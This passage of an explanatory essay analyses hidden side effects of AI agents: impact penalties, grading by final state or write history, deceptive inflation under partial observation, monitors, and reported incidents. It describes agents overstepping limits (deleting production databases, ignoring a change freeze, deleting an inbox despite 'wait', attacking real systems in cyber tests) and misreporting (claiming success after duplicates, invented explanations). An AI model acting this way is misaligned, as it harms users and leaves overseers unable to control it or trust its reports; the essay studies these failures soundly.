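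A true belief can also become false later. Suppose the agent finds an empty order list and tells the buyer that no order exists, which is true at that moment. If the original request then creates an order, the buyer will be wrong about it and may make a second purchase elsewhere.

Klassen and colleagues give a robot extra reward according to how well a person can do after the robot has finished. The person sees only part of the world, so this value has the form V(h, s), where h is the person's history and s is the actual state. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens as a result. For example, if an order exists, a buyer who has seen the confirmation will wait for the parcel, while one who has been told there is no order may spend another 120 pounds. A penalty based only on the shop's records would treat these two cases the same.

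The tests took place in a simulated kitchen, which a person used after the robot had cooked. Without the extra reward, the robot put dishes back in whichever cupboard was quicker, and the person lost 7 points looking for them. In a variant, the person checked only one cupboard and never finished their task. In another test, the robot knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. With the extra reward, the robot put things back where the person expected them and walked around the sign, and the person lost no points in any of the five tests.

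However, the robot could see everything in the kitchen, and the researchers specified the person's possible behavior by hand. An agent that sends email usually can't tell whether anyone has read it, so it would have to estimate the recipient's history as well as the state. Also, the method discourages false beliefs only when they lower the person's expected reward.

### Averaging the penalty over beliefs

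An agent that can't tell which state it is in could average the penalty over its belief state. In the earlier calculation, the probabilities after the timeout were 0.5 for no order, 0.3 for an order already placed and 0.2 for a request in flight. If every order carries the penalty of 0.5 from the two-state model, the expected penalty is (0.3 + 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.25. Without simulating delayed effects, the agent would count only orders that already exist and get 0.15.

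This average gives the agent no reason to avoid evidence. If the agent opens an up-to-date order list, it finds the order with probability 0.3, and its expected penalty rises to 0.5. Otherwise the list is empty, and the expected penalty falls to 0.286 × 0.5 = 0.143. The two outcomes average 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.143 = 0.25, the same as before the agent looked.

Penalizing changes in the belief itself would work much less well. Suppose the penalty is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, a common distance measure. Finding the order then moves the agent's belief by 0.7, and finding an empty list moves it by 0.3. The expected penalty for looking is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, which would give the agent a reason not to check even though looking changes nothing at the shop.

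Even the better version needs a model that separates "ordered" from "not ordered", because averaging can't restore a distinction that the model has dropped. It also needs accurate probabilities. If the agent estimates that only one timed-out request in twenty creates an order, its expected penalty is 0.025, a tenth of the earlier figure. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent penalized according to its own world model has an incentive to alter that model to make its impact appear small.

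Human feedback may not easily correct the probabilities. Saisubramanian and colleagues list this as an open problem because, under partial observability, a complaint applies to a belief rather than to a known state. An agent that presses again after a timeout will sometimes get a complaint from the buyer and sometimes not, even though its belief was the same each time. How cautious it becomes depends on how its developers combine these conflicting signals.

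### Penalizing types of action

The alternative is to penalize actions by kind, whatever state results. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a test world in which every tool declares one of four effects. A "pure" tool only calculates, a "read" tool looks at the state, a "write" tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a "destructive" tool makes one that nobody can undo. They classify tools by consequences, so sending an email is destructive because people have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. Placing an order is also destructive. Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent.

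Kovalenko and Redchych use these labels to set rules rather than a numerical penalty. Two of the rules are that the agent must ask for confirmation before any destructive call and must not repeat a non-idempotent write. A program can check a log of the agent's calls against these rules without knowing the hidden state. If the agent presses "Place order" again after the timeout, it breaks the second rule whether or not the first order exists.

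For the same reason, the rule can't identify the timeouts after which pressing again would be right. With the probabilities used above, no order exists or is on its way after half of all timeouts, and an agent that never presses again leaves the machine without its part each time. A fixed penalty for each press doesn't help either, since it is the same in both worlds. Labels help the agent decide when to be careful, but it still needs evidence about what happened.

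The labels also have to be correct and available to the agent. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models in an office setting and then tested them on shopping tools they had not seen. One model's task success on the shopping tools rose from 74 to 83 percent, but its safe behavior carried over only partly. Models that had not seen the labels learned to ask for confirmation when they recognized particular tool names, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little with new tools. An agent that clicks through a website usually has no labels and has to guess an action's effects from the button.

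An action correctly labeled a "read" can still do harm. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", in which looking at something prevents the agent from making a change it needs to make, with no way to undo this within the task. A penalty that exempts all reads would miss these effects.

### When unseen effects become cheaper

A penalty on visible change can also affect which action the agent chooses. Suppose the agent can order the part through the buyer's account, where the order appears in a list it can read, or through a guest checkout, which leaves no record it can see. The account order is worth 100 points to the buyer, and the guest order is worth 95 because it is harder to cancel. Each action creates one order, but only the account order counts as a change in the agent's model, with a deviation of 0.5.

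| Weight on the penalty | Account order | Guest order | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 100 | 95 | account |
| β = 8 | 96 | 95 | account |
| β = 20 | 90 | 95 | guest |

Once β exceeds 10, the agent prefers the order it can't observe. Raising β to make the agent more careful would strengthen this preference. The higher total reward is enough to explain the agent's choice, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. This result follows from the formula, not from an experiment, but it is a reason to check which effects a penalty covers before increasing its weight.

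### Few applications to language-model agents

Little work from 2025 and 2026 applies impact measures to language-model agents. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability, as do Kovalenko and Redchych, but both pairs classify actions or tools instead of calculating a penalty. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) evaluates agents without setting them particular goals by estimating *empowerment*, a related measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the future state. Krakovna and colleagues had considered penalizing a loss of empowerment but noted that this penalty would miss some side effects. An agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might have as much influence over the future as before, even though the sushi was gone.

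The closest application is by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who adapt AUP so that it no longer needs a model of every state. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules, score each action the agent is considering. They also score a cautious default action a₀, such as deferring to a person. The penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

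where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action.

In a modified version of SWE-bench, which tests software repair, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that the researchers had made misaligned. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both tests, the violation rate stayed close to the researchers' target.

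This method has an advantage over reachability in the part-order example because an overseer that reads the agent's history could give a low score to a second press after a timeout, even without knowing whether the first order exists. But the absolute value also penalizes actions that the overseers prefer to the default. If they rated opening the order list well above asking a person, the method would penalize the agent for opening it.

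The method also depends on someone noticing harm after it happens. It adjusts λ after each step by the rule

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is the loss observed after the step, α is the target rate and η sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati prove that the average observed loss settles at or below the target. A duplicate order that nobody notices counts as a loss of 0. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, each such step lowers λ by 0.005, and a hundred of them lower it by 0.5. A run of unnoticed duplicates would therefore make the agent less cautious.

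## Grading and training by the final state

A grader, the person or program that scores an agent's run, also receives evidence of only part of what the agent changed. Let τ be everything that happened in a run, including changes the agent never saw, and let O(τ) be the evidence the grader receives. If a clean run τ and a run τ′ with a hidden extra effect leave the same evidence, O(τ) = O(τ′), the grader has no basis for scoring them differently.

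Suppose the agent presses "Place order" again after the timeout and buys a second part. It then notices the second order, cancels it and gets 120 pounds back. In a clean run, it checks the order list first and buys only one. Both runs end with one part on its way and 120 pounds gone from the account.

| Evidence | Clean run | Run with a refunded second charge |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | "One part ordered" | the same, unless the agent mentions the second order |
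| The final screenshot | a confirmation page for one part | the same page |
| The final database state | one open order, balance 120 pounds lower | the same, unless the database keeps cancelled orders or individual payments |
| The full history of effects | one charge | two charges and a refund |

The difference may matter to the buyer. If the second charge overdrew their account, the bank may charge a fee that doesn't appear in the shop's database.

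The agent's report is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. In LIMBO, agents reported success in 90 percent of the episodes that contained a duplicate.

### Judging from screenshots

In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader loses by working from screenshots. They built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with checkers that read files, databases and application settings directly. For 120 completed runs, they compared the checkers and a language-model judge with human verdicts. Besides the last screenshot, the judge read the agent's action log, picked out the steps that seemed relevant and could ask for further images. It agreed with the human verdict on 95 runs, compared with 113 for the checkers. Many of the mistakes the judge missed were tiny on screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones.

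Direct inspection also produces errors. In a separate set of 450 simple tasks, Wei and colleagues traced 76 disagreements to faulty checkers, and an automatic repair procedure fixed 68 of them. Before such repairs, the checkers agreed with people on 85 percent of the 120 runs. A checker also tests only the properties on its list, about seven per task. If none of them concerns the outbox, sending an unrequested email doesn't lower the score.

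*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice such extras. Annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Pairing each recording with the other instruction produced 850 runs that look competent but don't do what the instruction asks. The benchmark classes 232 of them as bad side effects, meaning the run achieves the goal but an unrequested action creates cost, exposure or cleanup work. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.7 passed one of these runs that publishes changelog content the instruction didn't ask for and another that posts a project update to a company-wide #all-staff channel.

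On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching through the run. It accepted 72 percent of the valid runs and rejected 90 percent of the mismatched ones. Across the whole benchmark, it identified 24 percent of the side-effect cases as side effects, and the next best judge identified 12 percent. The judges rejected some of the remaining cases but named a different kind of mistake. The recordings show people correctly doing a closely related task, so they can't be used to measure how often agents cause side effects.

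In this test, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot could not distinguish valid runs from mismatched ones. It passed 41 percent of the valid runs and 43 percent of the mismatched ones.

### Comparing databases

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, grade agents by what they leave in the database. Their sandbox, Thinkingbox, has 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. After each run, a program compares the final database with the only final state accepted for that task. A missing change, a wrong value or an extra record fails the run, so nobody has to list every possible unwanted effect in advance.

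The researchers examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to find out what weaker evidence would miss. In 81 percent of them, the agent had called a tool that changes records and ended with a normal closing message. In 67 percent, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error. A grader that relied on these signs would have passed most of the failures. The database comparison found an extra, unintended change in 43 percent of them.

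For 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict does not depend on what the agent tells the user. An agent could change a booking correctly, tell the customer that the change failed, and still pass.

Whether this kind of grading catches a refunded charge depends on how the database stores payments. If it keeps a separate row for each one, as in the accountants' books Gray described, the final state contains two extra rows, one for the charge and one for the refund, and the run fails. If it stores only the current balance, the refund restores the expected value and the run passes.

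### Counting every write

*Task Success Is Not Enough*, published in October 2026, grades the history of an agent's writes as well as the result. It defines the unwanted effects of a run τ as

CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) \ (A ∪ B),

where CD stands for "collateral damage", the paper's term, and the backslash means "except those in". W(τ) lists every write that succeeded, A contains the writes that the user authorized, and B allows for a little bookkeeping, such as marking a message as read while answering it. The grader describes each write by its tool, action, target record and changed fields, and by whether it reaches an outsider.

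In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a software fault. The agent replies, then adds a comment to a linked internal ticket. The reply meets the goal, but the comment is outside A and B, so it counts as an unwanted effect. Four of the eleven tested models added the comment.

A later refund would not remove the original charge from W, so this measure can detect a charge that a comparison of balances would miss. But it can miss duplicates. If the agent sends the same authorized reply twice, both writes have the same description, and a set contains each description only once, so the difference is empty, just as it would be after one reply. Two orders for the same part would also go undetected unless the grader treated each order as a separate record. A test for exactly-once effects therefore has to count the writes as well as check whether the user authorized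 them.

The eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks once, for 2,211 runs. In 337 of these, the agent made at least one unauthorized write. Of those runs, 252 also met the user's goal, and 169 had an unauthorized effect that people outside the workspace could see.

In 192 of the 252 runs, the request was ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent was supposed to ask before doing anything, so the benchmark authorized no writes and set no goal conditions, and it counts an empty list of conditions as met. The other 60 runs met a real goal and make up 4.1 percent of the 1,477 successful runs on unambiguous tasks. That percentage is the better estimate of how often a grader that checked only the goal would miss an unauthorized write in this benchmark.

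Such a grader would also rate GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 about equally, since they met the goal in 88.1 and 87.6 percent of runs. However, GPT-5.4 made unauthorized writes in 7.5 percent of runs, compared with 23.9 percent for DeepSeek V3.2.

### What a limited view rewards

Developers often train agents using a grader's score as the reward. Two policies that produce the same evidence with the same probabilities earn the same expected reward, so training gives the agent no reason to avoid an effect that the evidence leaves out. An impact measure gives it one only if the measure's own model includes the effect. If the action that causes the hidden effect also makes visible success more likely, training favors that action.

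*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem theoretically for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an agent's runs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. It assumes that a person sees only part of each run and forms a belief about the rest, whereas previous analyses had assumed that people see everything. In its model, the person usually prefers the run that seems better, and does so more reliably when the apparent difference is large.

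Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its value as the evaluator estimates it. Suppose training finds a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that, compared with a truly best policy that does not also look best, it must show at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: people overestimate it by more, and it looks better to them.
- *Overjustification*: it gives up true value so that people underestimate it less. An agent might choose an overpriced courier because the evaluator can see the tracking page.

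Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, so an agent that has learned to press the button until a confirmation page appears can show deceptive inflation.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. Write Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) for the amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy. If π* is truly best and π′ only looks best, then

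Δ(π′) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π′).

Since π′ has the highest observed value, J_obs(π′) ≥ J_obs(π*). Replacing each J_obs with J + Δ and rearranging gives the inequality. A worse policy can therefore score highest only if the evaluator's overestimate of it exceeds its overestimate of π* by at least the true value lost.

For the part order, suppose the buyer gains 100 points from getting the part and loses 120 from a duplicate, and the evaluator checks only whether the agent obtained the part. A cautious policy checks first and stops if it is still unsure. It gets the part in 90 percent of tasks and never orders twice. A second policy keeps submitting the order until it sees a confirmation page, so it always gets the part but orders a duplicate in 30 percent of tasks.

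| Policy | Evaluator's estimate | True value | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, stop if unsure | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Press until confirmed | 100 | 64 | 36 |

A policy of pressing until confirmed appears 10 points better but is actually 26 points worse. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal under the evaluator's estimate, so it doesn't predict how often ordinary training will produce such a policy.

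The same selection can happen without training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested a prompt that told agents to ask for confirmation before writing to outsiders or to records the user hadn't named. With GPT-5.4, the share of runs with unauthorized writes fell from 18.3 to 5.2 percent, but the share that met the goal also fell, from 95.7 to 79.1 percent. A developer who looked only at how many runs met the goal would discard the prompt.

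Rewarding the final database state avoids some of these problems because an agent that leaves extra records gets no reward. Li, Ko and colleagues used Thinkingbox's verdicts to train Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, and its success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent. So agents can learn from such a reward, but the reward still has the same blind spots, and an agent trained on database state alone has no incentive to tell the customer the truth.

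### Training with a wider view

Li, Liu and colleagues tried to correct the reward by adding a second model, a monitor, that reads the whole run and reports any deception it finds. A verifier checks each report, and confirmed deception reduces the agent's reward. In the example above, a penalty of 120 points for every duplicate would lower the second policy's score to its true value of 64. The researchers prove that with large enough penalties the agent gains nothing from deception if the verifier is perfect, and that this still holds if the verifier's errors are small.

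The tests of the method used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with the strongest alternative, the method did 26.0 percent better at reducing deception in role-playing tasks and 39.8 percent better at completing tasks without deception in a simulated shop. The gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. These results are evidence that a wider view changes what an agent learns, although the tests measured deception rather than lasting changes such as duplicate orders.

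The proof also assumes the monitor has a record of the full state at every step. A monitor that reads only a shopping agent's transcript sees the timeout and the basket page, so it can't tell whether an order exists either. It would also need the shop's records.

Another problem can arise when the reward model has more information than the people who label its training data. If it reads full runs containing duplicate orders that those people couldn't see, it may learn from their approval that duplicates are harmless. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore proposes showing the reward model only what the people saw. This removes the mismatch, and in theory the model might then generalize to fuller evidence. But it would probably need some examples in which people saw a duplicate order to learn that duplicates are bad.

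Even a grader that observes more may leave gaps that a policy can learn to exploit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), policies adapt to improved oversight, and their behavior keeps shifting toward what the evaluation measures as long as the evaluation covers only part of the objective.

### The case for grading only the result

Inspecting a full history with GPT-5.5, the best judge in Lù and colleagues' test, cost about 40 cents per run, so judging 100,000 training runs would cost roughly $40,000. Human review took just over three hours per recording. A program can read a log of writes much more cheaply, but someone first has to specify which writes each task permits.

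Complete logs also exist mainly in sandboxes. The graders in *Task Success Is Not Enough* and Thinkingbox have access to the starting state and control every service the agent can change. To build the same log for a real purchase, a developer would need records from the shop, the payment processor and the bank, and still couldn't see who had read the confirmation email.

Another objection is that grading an agent's history strictly can penalize legitimate ways of doing a task. One agent may edit a spreadsheet by clicking, while another runs a script that creates and deletes a temporary file. Wei and colleagues could compare both kinds of agent on 343 tasks because their checkers test only the result. A history grader needs a rule for whether the temporary file counts against the second agent.

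People don't always agree on whether a write is authorized. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three annotators judged 106 possible writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts and reached no clear majority on 28. Of the 58 writes the benchmark prohibits, a majority considered six authorized, but no majority objected to any of the 48 it permits. The benchmark therefore tends to be strict, and an agent trained on its verdicts might learn to avoid some helpful work. Under looser rules, the share of runs with unwanted effects falls from 15.2 to 13.3 percent if the grader allows extra changes to a record the user had already authorized the agent to change, and to 7.6 percent if it counts only effects visible to outsiders.

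Grading only the final state can also be too strict. Thinkingbox accepts a single final state per task, so its designers had to leave out tasks with several defensible outcomes.

Some graders combine the two kinds of evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges. One inspects the computer's final state with read-only tools. The other looks for the step where the run first went wrong, using descriptions of what changed between consecutive screenshots. A separate model writes these descriptions without being given the task. A run passes only if both judges accept it, but if success depends on something temporary, the final-state judge gives no verdict and the step-level judge decides alone. This method doesn't need a complete log of effects, but the judges could notice a refunded charge only if it appeared in a screenshot or left a trace on the computer.

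## What incident reports show

When an agent does damage outside a test, nobody has the complete log of effects that a sandbox provides. The evidence usually comes from the person who ran the agent, the company whose service it changed, or a few screenshots. It still helps to ask four questions about each incident: what the agent observed, what it committed, whether another available observation would have revealed the difference, and whether anyone could undo the effect.

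The answers help separate hidden state from other causes of damage. An agent can also do damage by ignoring an instruction, using access it should never have had, or making a mistake about something it could see. Several of these causes often combine.

### A staging task and a production database

Software companies usually test changes in a *staging* environment, separate from *production*, the version their customers use. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent working in staging deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. Using an access token it found in an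 unrelated file, it sent a single request that deleted the volume, which held the production data.

The request contained the volume's identifier and nothing about the environment. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent could have checked without changing anything, because Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* already listed a query for the details of a volume in a specific environment.

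Hidden state explains why the deletion was so damaging, but not why the agent deleted anything. Nobody had asked it to, and even deleting a staging volume would have been unauthorized. The agent also had too much access, because the token Crane had created to add and remove web domains worked for every operation in the account. Crane blames Railway for not offering narrower tokens. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project or environment did exist, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. The request would have failed with a token limited to staging, whatever the agent believed about the volume.

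People confuse volumes as well. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, had two volumes attached at the same path, which stopped a database from starting (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). The customer deleted one with the same API call, and it turned out to hold the production data. The shared path couldn't show which volume held that data. The post doesn't mention an agent.

Railway allowed 48 hours to restore a volume deleted through its dashboard, but its API deleted volumes immediately. An agent that knew only the dashboard's rule would have wrongly expected the same 48 hours after an API deletion. Railway extended the restore period to API deletions after the PocketOS incident.

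In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted production data although the user, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) and described the agent as working "in development". According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, however, Replit used one database for previews, testing and production at the time. An agent that assumed its changes in development couldn't reach live data would have been wrong. But the agent could have obeyed the freeze without knowing this, so the main failure was that it ignored an instruction. Replit responded by separating the databases.

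### When the record of past effects is missing or wrong

In February 2026, the developer Alexey Grigorev was using the agent Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a *state file* listing what it manages. Grigorev (alexeyondata) explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that the state file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to create a second set.

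These were duplicate effects, although no reply had gone missing. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed. The agent then queried AWS directly to distinguish the duplicates from the originals. Running the same query earlier could have prevented them.

The cleanup did far more damage. Grigorev copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets, but the agent replaced the current file with the old one, which described the production systems of a course platform. It then ran the command that deletes everything listed in the state file, arguing that this would be simpler than removing the duplicates individually. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its network and load balancers.

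Grigorev had read the agent's argument and found it logical, and it would have been if the agent had used the right file. A list of what the command was about to delete would have revealed the mistake. The agent hadn't disobeyed an instruction, and it had earlier advised against managing both projects from one Terraform setup. Grigorev blames himself for letting it run such commands without review.

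Another agent lost track of what was in its cryptocurrency wallet, as its owner recounts in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (pashpashpash). The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of one token to give to strangers who begged for money online. The token's creator had earlier given it about 52 million tokens. After a session crashed, the agent learned from its old conversations that it made these gifts, but not that it already held tokens. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them to a stranger.

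Of these incidents, this one fits the definition of hidden state most closely. If the agent held x tokens and bought d more, the balance shows only x + d. A balance of 52 million could mean that the agent had just bought all of them or that it already held nearly all of them. Checking the balance before the purchase would have revealed x. The price was also a clue, because if 52 million tokens were worth $450,000, $300 would buy only about 35,000. The agent could not reverse the transfer by itself. The account calls for some caution because it comes from the agent's owner, and attention to the story earned the wallet trading fees.

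### Backups that nobody could see at first

In three of these incidents, the person or agent looking for a way back had wrong or incomplete information about whether one existed.

| Incident | What seemed to be the case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | the latest recoverable backup was three months old | Railway recovered the database |
| Grigorev's course platform | AWS's console showed no snapshots | AWS support found one and restored it after 24 hours |
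| Replit | the agent told Lemkin that rollback wouldn't work | Lemkin recovered the data manually |

Crane wrote that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab later explained that the API call had made the backups look unavailable in the interface, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the recovery. Yet a Railway employee had told antjanlaban that the same call was immediate and permanent, so even a provider's staff may not know whether an effect is irreversible.

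The recoveries did not reverse everything. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their schedules from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some new customers whose accounts were missing from the restored three-month-old database. These deletions fail Waghmare and Sufi's test for exact restoration because other people had already acted on the changed state. In the PocketOS and AWS cases, recovery also needed another company's help.

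### A rule that dropped out of memory

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Fortune (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part. The software developer Simon Willison describes screenshots in which the agent keeps working while Yue sends it a series of messages, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 p.m. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

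The agent could read the emails, so it could see the relevant state of the inbox, but it seems to have lost the instruction to wait. According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction of the agent's history, and the agent lost the instruction in the process. An agent told to delete and an agent told to wait could then have had the same text to work from. Asking Yue before the first deletion would have shown which instruction applied. The workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox, but if Yue's explanation is right, that inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction.

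Yue's reconstruction leaves some things open. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, but said she might have missed one. In the mailbox experiment modeled on this incident, some agents deleted messages even after the researchers restored the rule. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the deletions continued after Yue's later messages. Those messages could stop the agent only if its program passed them to the model between commands and the model obeyed.

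### Failures and successes misread

In another incident, an agent lost a user's files because it misjudged the result of its own command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* summarizes a July 2025 report by Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was using Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The agent failed to create a folder, then tried to move files into it as if it existed. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command may instead rename each file to the folder's name, so each file can overwrite the one before. According to Gupta, only one file survived, and attempts to restore the others failed.

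Listing the folder before moving the files would have shown that it wasn't there. The agent had permission to move the files, so this looks like a plain error. The account comes from the user, and the database's editors are careful to call it a report.

A service can also report success when an action has failed. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user describes trying to delete an unused volume several times. The service reported success, but the volume was still there when the user listed the volumes after each attempt. An agent that trusted the success message would have told its user that the data was gone, which could matter if the volume held personal records.

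### Told that it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), argued that a target that looks real is not clear evidence that it is real, because such tests often include realistic details. By that reasoning, a realistic simulation and the real internet might seem observation-equivalent. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models discounted considerable evidence that their targets were real.

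The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Researchers took the tool results from its incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognized such evidence in its written reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

The two figures measure slightly different things. The researchers asked the separate copies whether each result was real, while the 1 percent figure is based on remarks the model made unprompted. In 27 percent of actions, the model's reasoning didn't address whether the results were real. That explains only some of the gap, because in another 72 percent the model described the results as part of the simulation.

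The instructions gave the model a good reason to start with a low probability that the systems were real. Suppose it began at 1 percent, then received ten independent results that were each twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation. The odds would rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of 91 percent. If the simulation were perfect, each result would be equally likely to come from either, and the probability would stay at 1 percent. The judgments of the separate copies suggest that the actual results were informative.

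Recognizing the evidence might not have been enough to stop the model. Anthropic reran it from a point in the transcript just before it committed to a harmful plan, with and without added signs that its surroundings were real. The model said the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns with the signs, compared with about 11 percent without them. It still took actions outside the test's boundaries in about 45 percent of reruns either way. It abandoned the original plan only when the tool results included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet. Anthropic calls this willingness to continue "recklessness" and treats it as a separate problem from the biased reading of evidence.

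Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because its name matched the fictional target's. The model almost never questioned its mistaken belief that the attack was authorized. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model went ahead much less often.

The assessment is also relevant to Yue's inbox. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent if three of its own turns followed the reminder. An instruction can evidently lose much of its effect while it is still in the agent's context, so a missing rule isn't the only reason an agent might break one.

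### Explanations written afterwards

In November 2026, the investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs that were not on the shopping list he had given an AI agent. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports the incident from screenshots Smith posted. The agent had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the basket. It wrote of "the cart you checked out", which suggests Smith placed the order. Before checkout, either of them could have compared the basket with the list and removed the eggs, but after delivery even a refund would have left Smith with the eggs.

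Nothing about the shop was hidden, so this was a plain error, but nobody could recover the reason for it. The agent found no note explaining why it had chosen four cartons of eggs. It suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the list. When Smith answered that the list had no such line, it said that it must have added them for no reason. Both explanations were guesses. A note made at the time could have shown whether the eggs came from the photo, an earlier conversation or somewhere else. The only evidence for this incident is one user's screenshots.

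Crane presents the PocketOS agent's explanation as a confession. The explanation fits the known facts, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted because the agent wrote it afterward, when Crane asked for a reason. The request is much better evidence, because Crane and Railway both published the same command. In the Replit case, the agent's statement about the state of the world was wrong, since the data could be recovered.

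Anthropic found that a model's account of its actions can change with how someone asks. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 percent of its answers to a follow-up question, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models' reasoning described the targets as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs.

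### Duplicates and what goes unreported

Grigorev's cloud resources are the only duplicated effects in the incidents above. In May, Willison (2026) quoted an account of repeated messages from an agent that ordered supplies in an experiment. After making a mistake, the agent often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. These were attempts at compensation, and each one took up a supplier's time. Willison objects to experiments that take up outsiders' time in this way, and wants a person to approve such messages before they go out.

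None of these cases involves an agent that paid twice because a reply was lost. This is weak evidence about how often it happens, because people are much more likely to notice and publish some failures than others. A company whose database disappears knows within minutes, and a founder may write about it to millions of readers. A buyer who receives two replacement parts may assume the shop made a mistake, return one and tell nobody. A client who receives the same email twice will probably ignore the second copy. The agent may not mention the duplicate either. In LIMBO, most agents that caused a duplicate reported success.

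Uneven reporting could make the rarer kind of failure look more common. As an invented example, suppose agents cause 100 serious deletions and 10,000 duplicate orders in a year. If one deletion in five becomes public but only one duplicate order in 5,000 does, the public record contains 20 deletions and 2 duplicate orders. A reader of that record would conclude that deletions were ten times as common as duplicate orders, when duplicate orders were actually a hundred times as common.

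Incident databases have the same bias. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases automatically from news sources. The AI Incident Database groups close variants of an incident under the first one submitted, so a common failure can appear as a single entry. Neither database can be used to estimate how often agents duplicate an effect.

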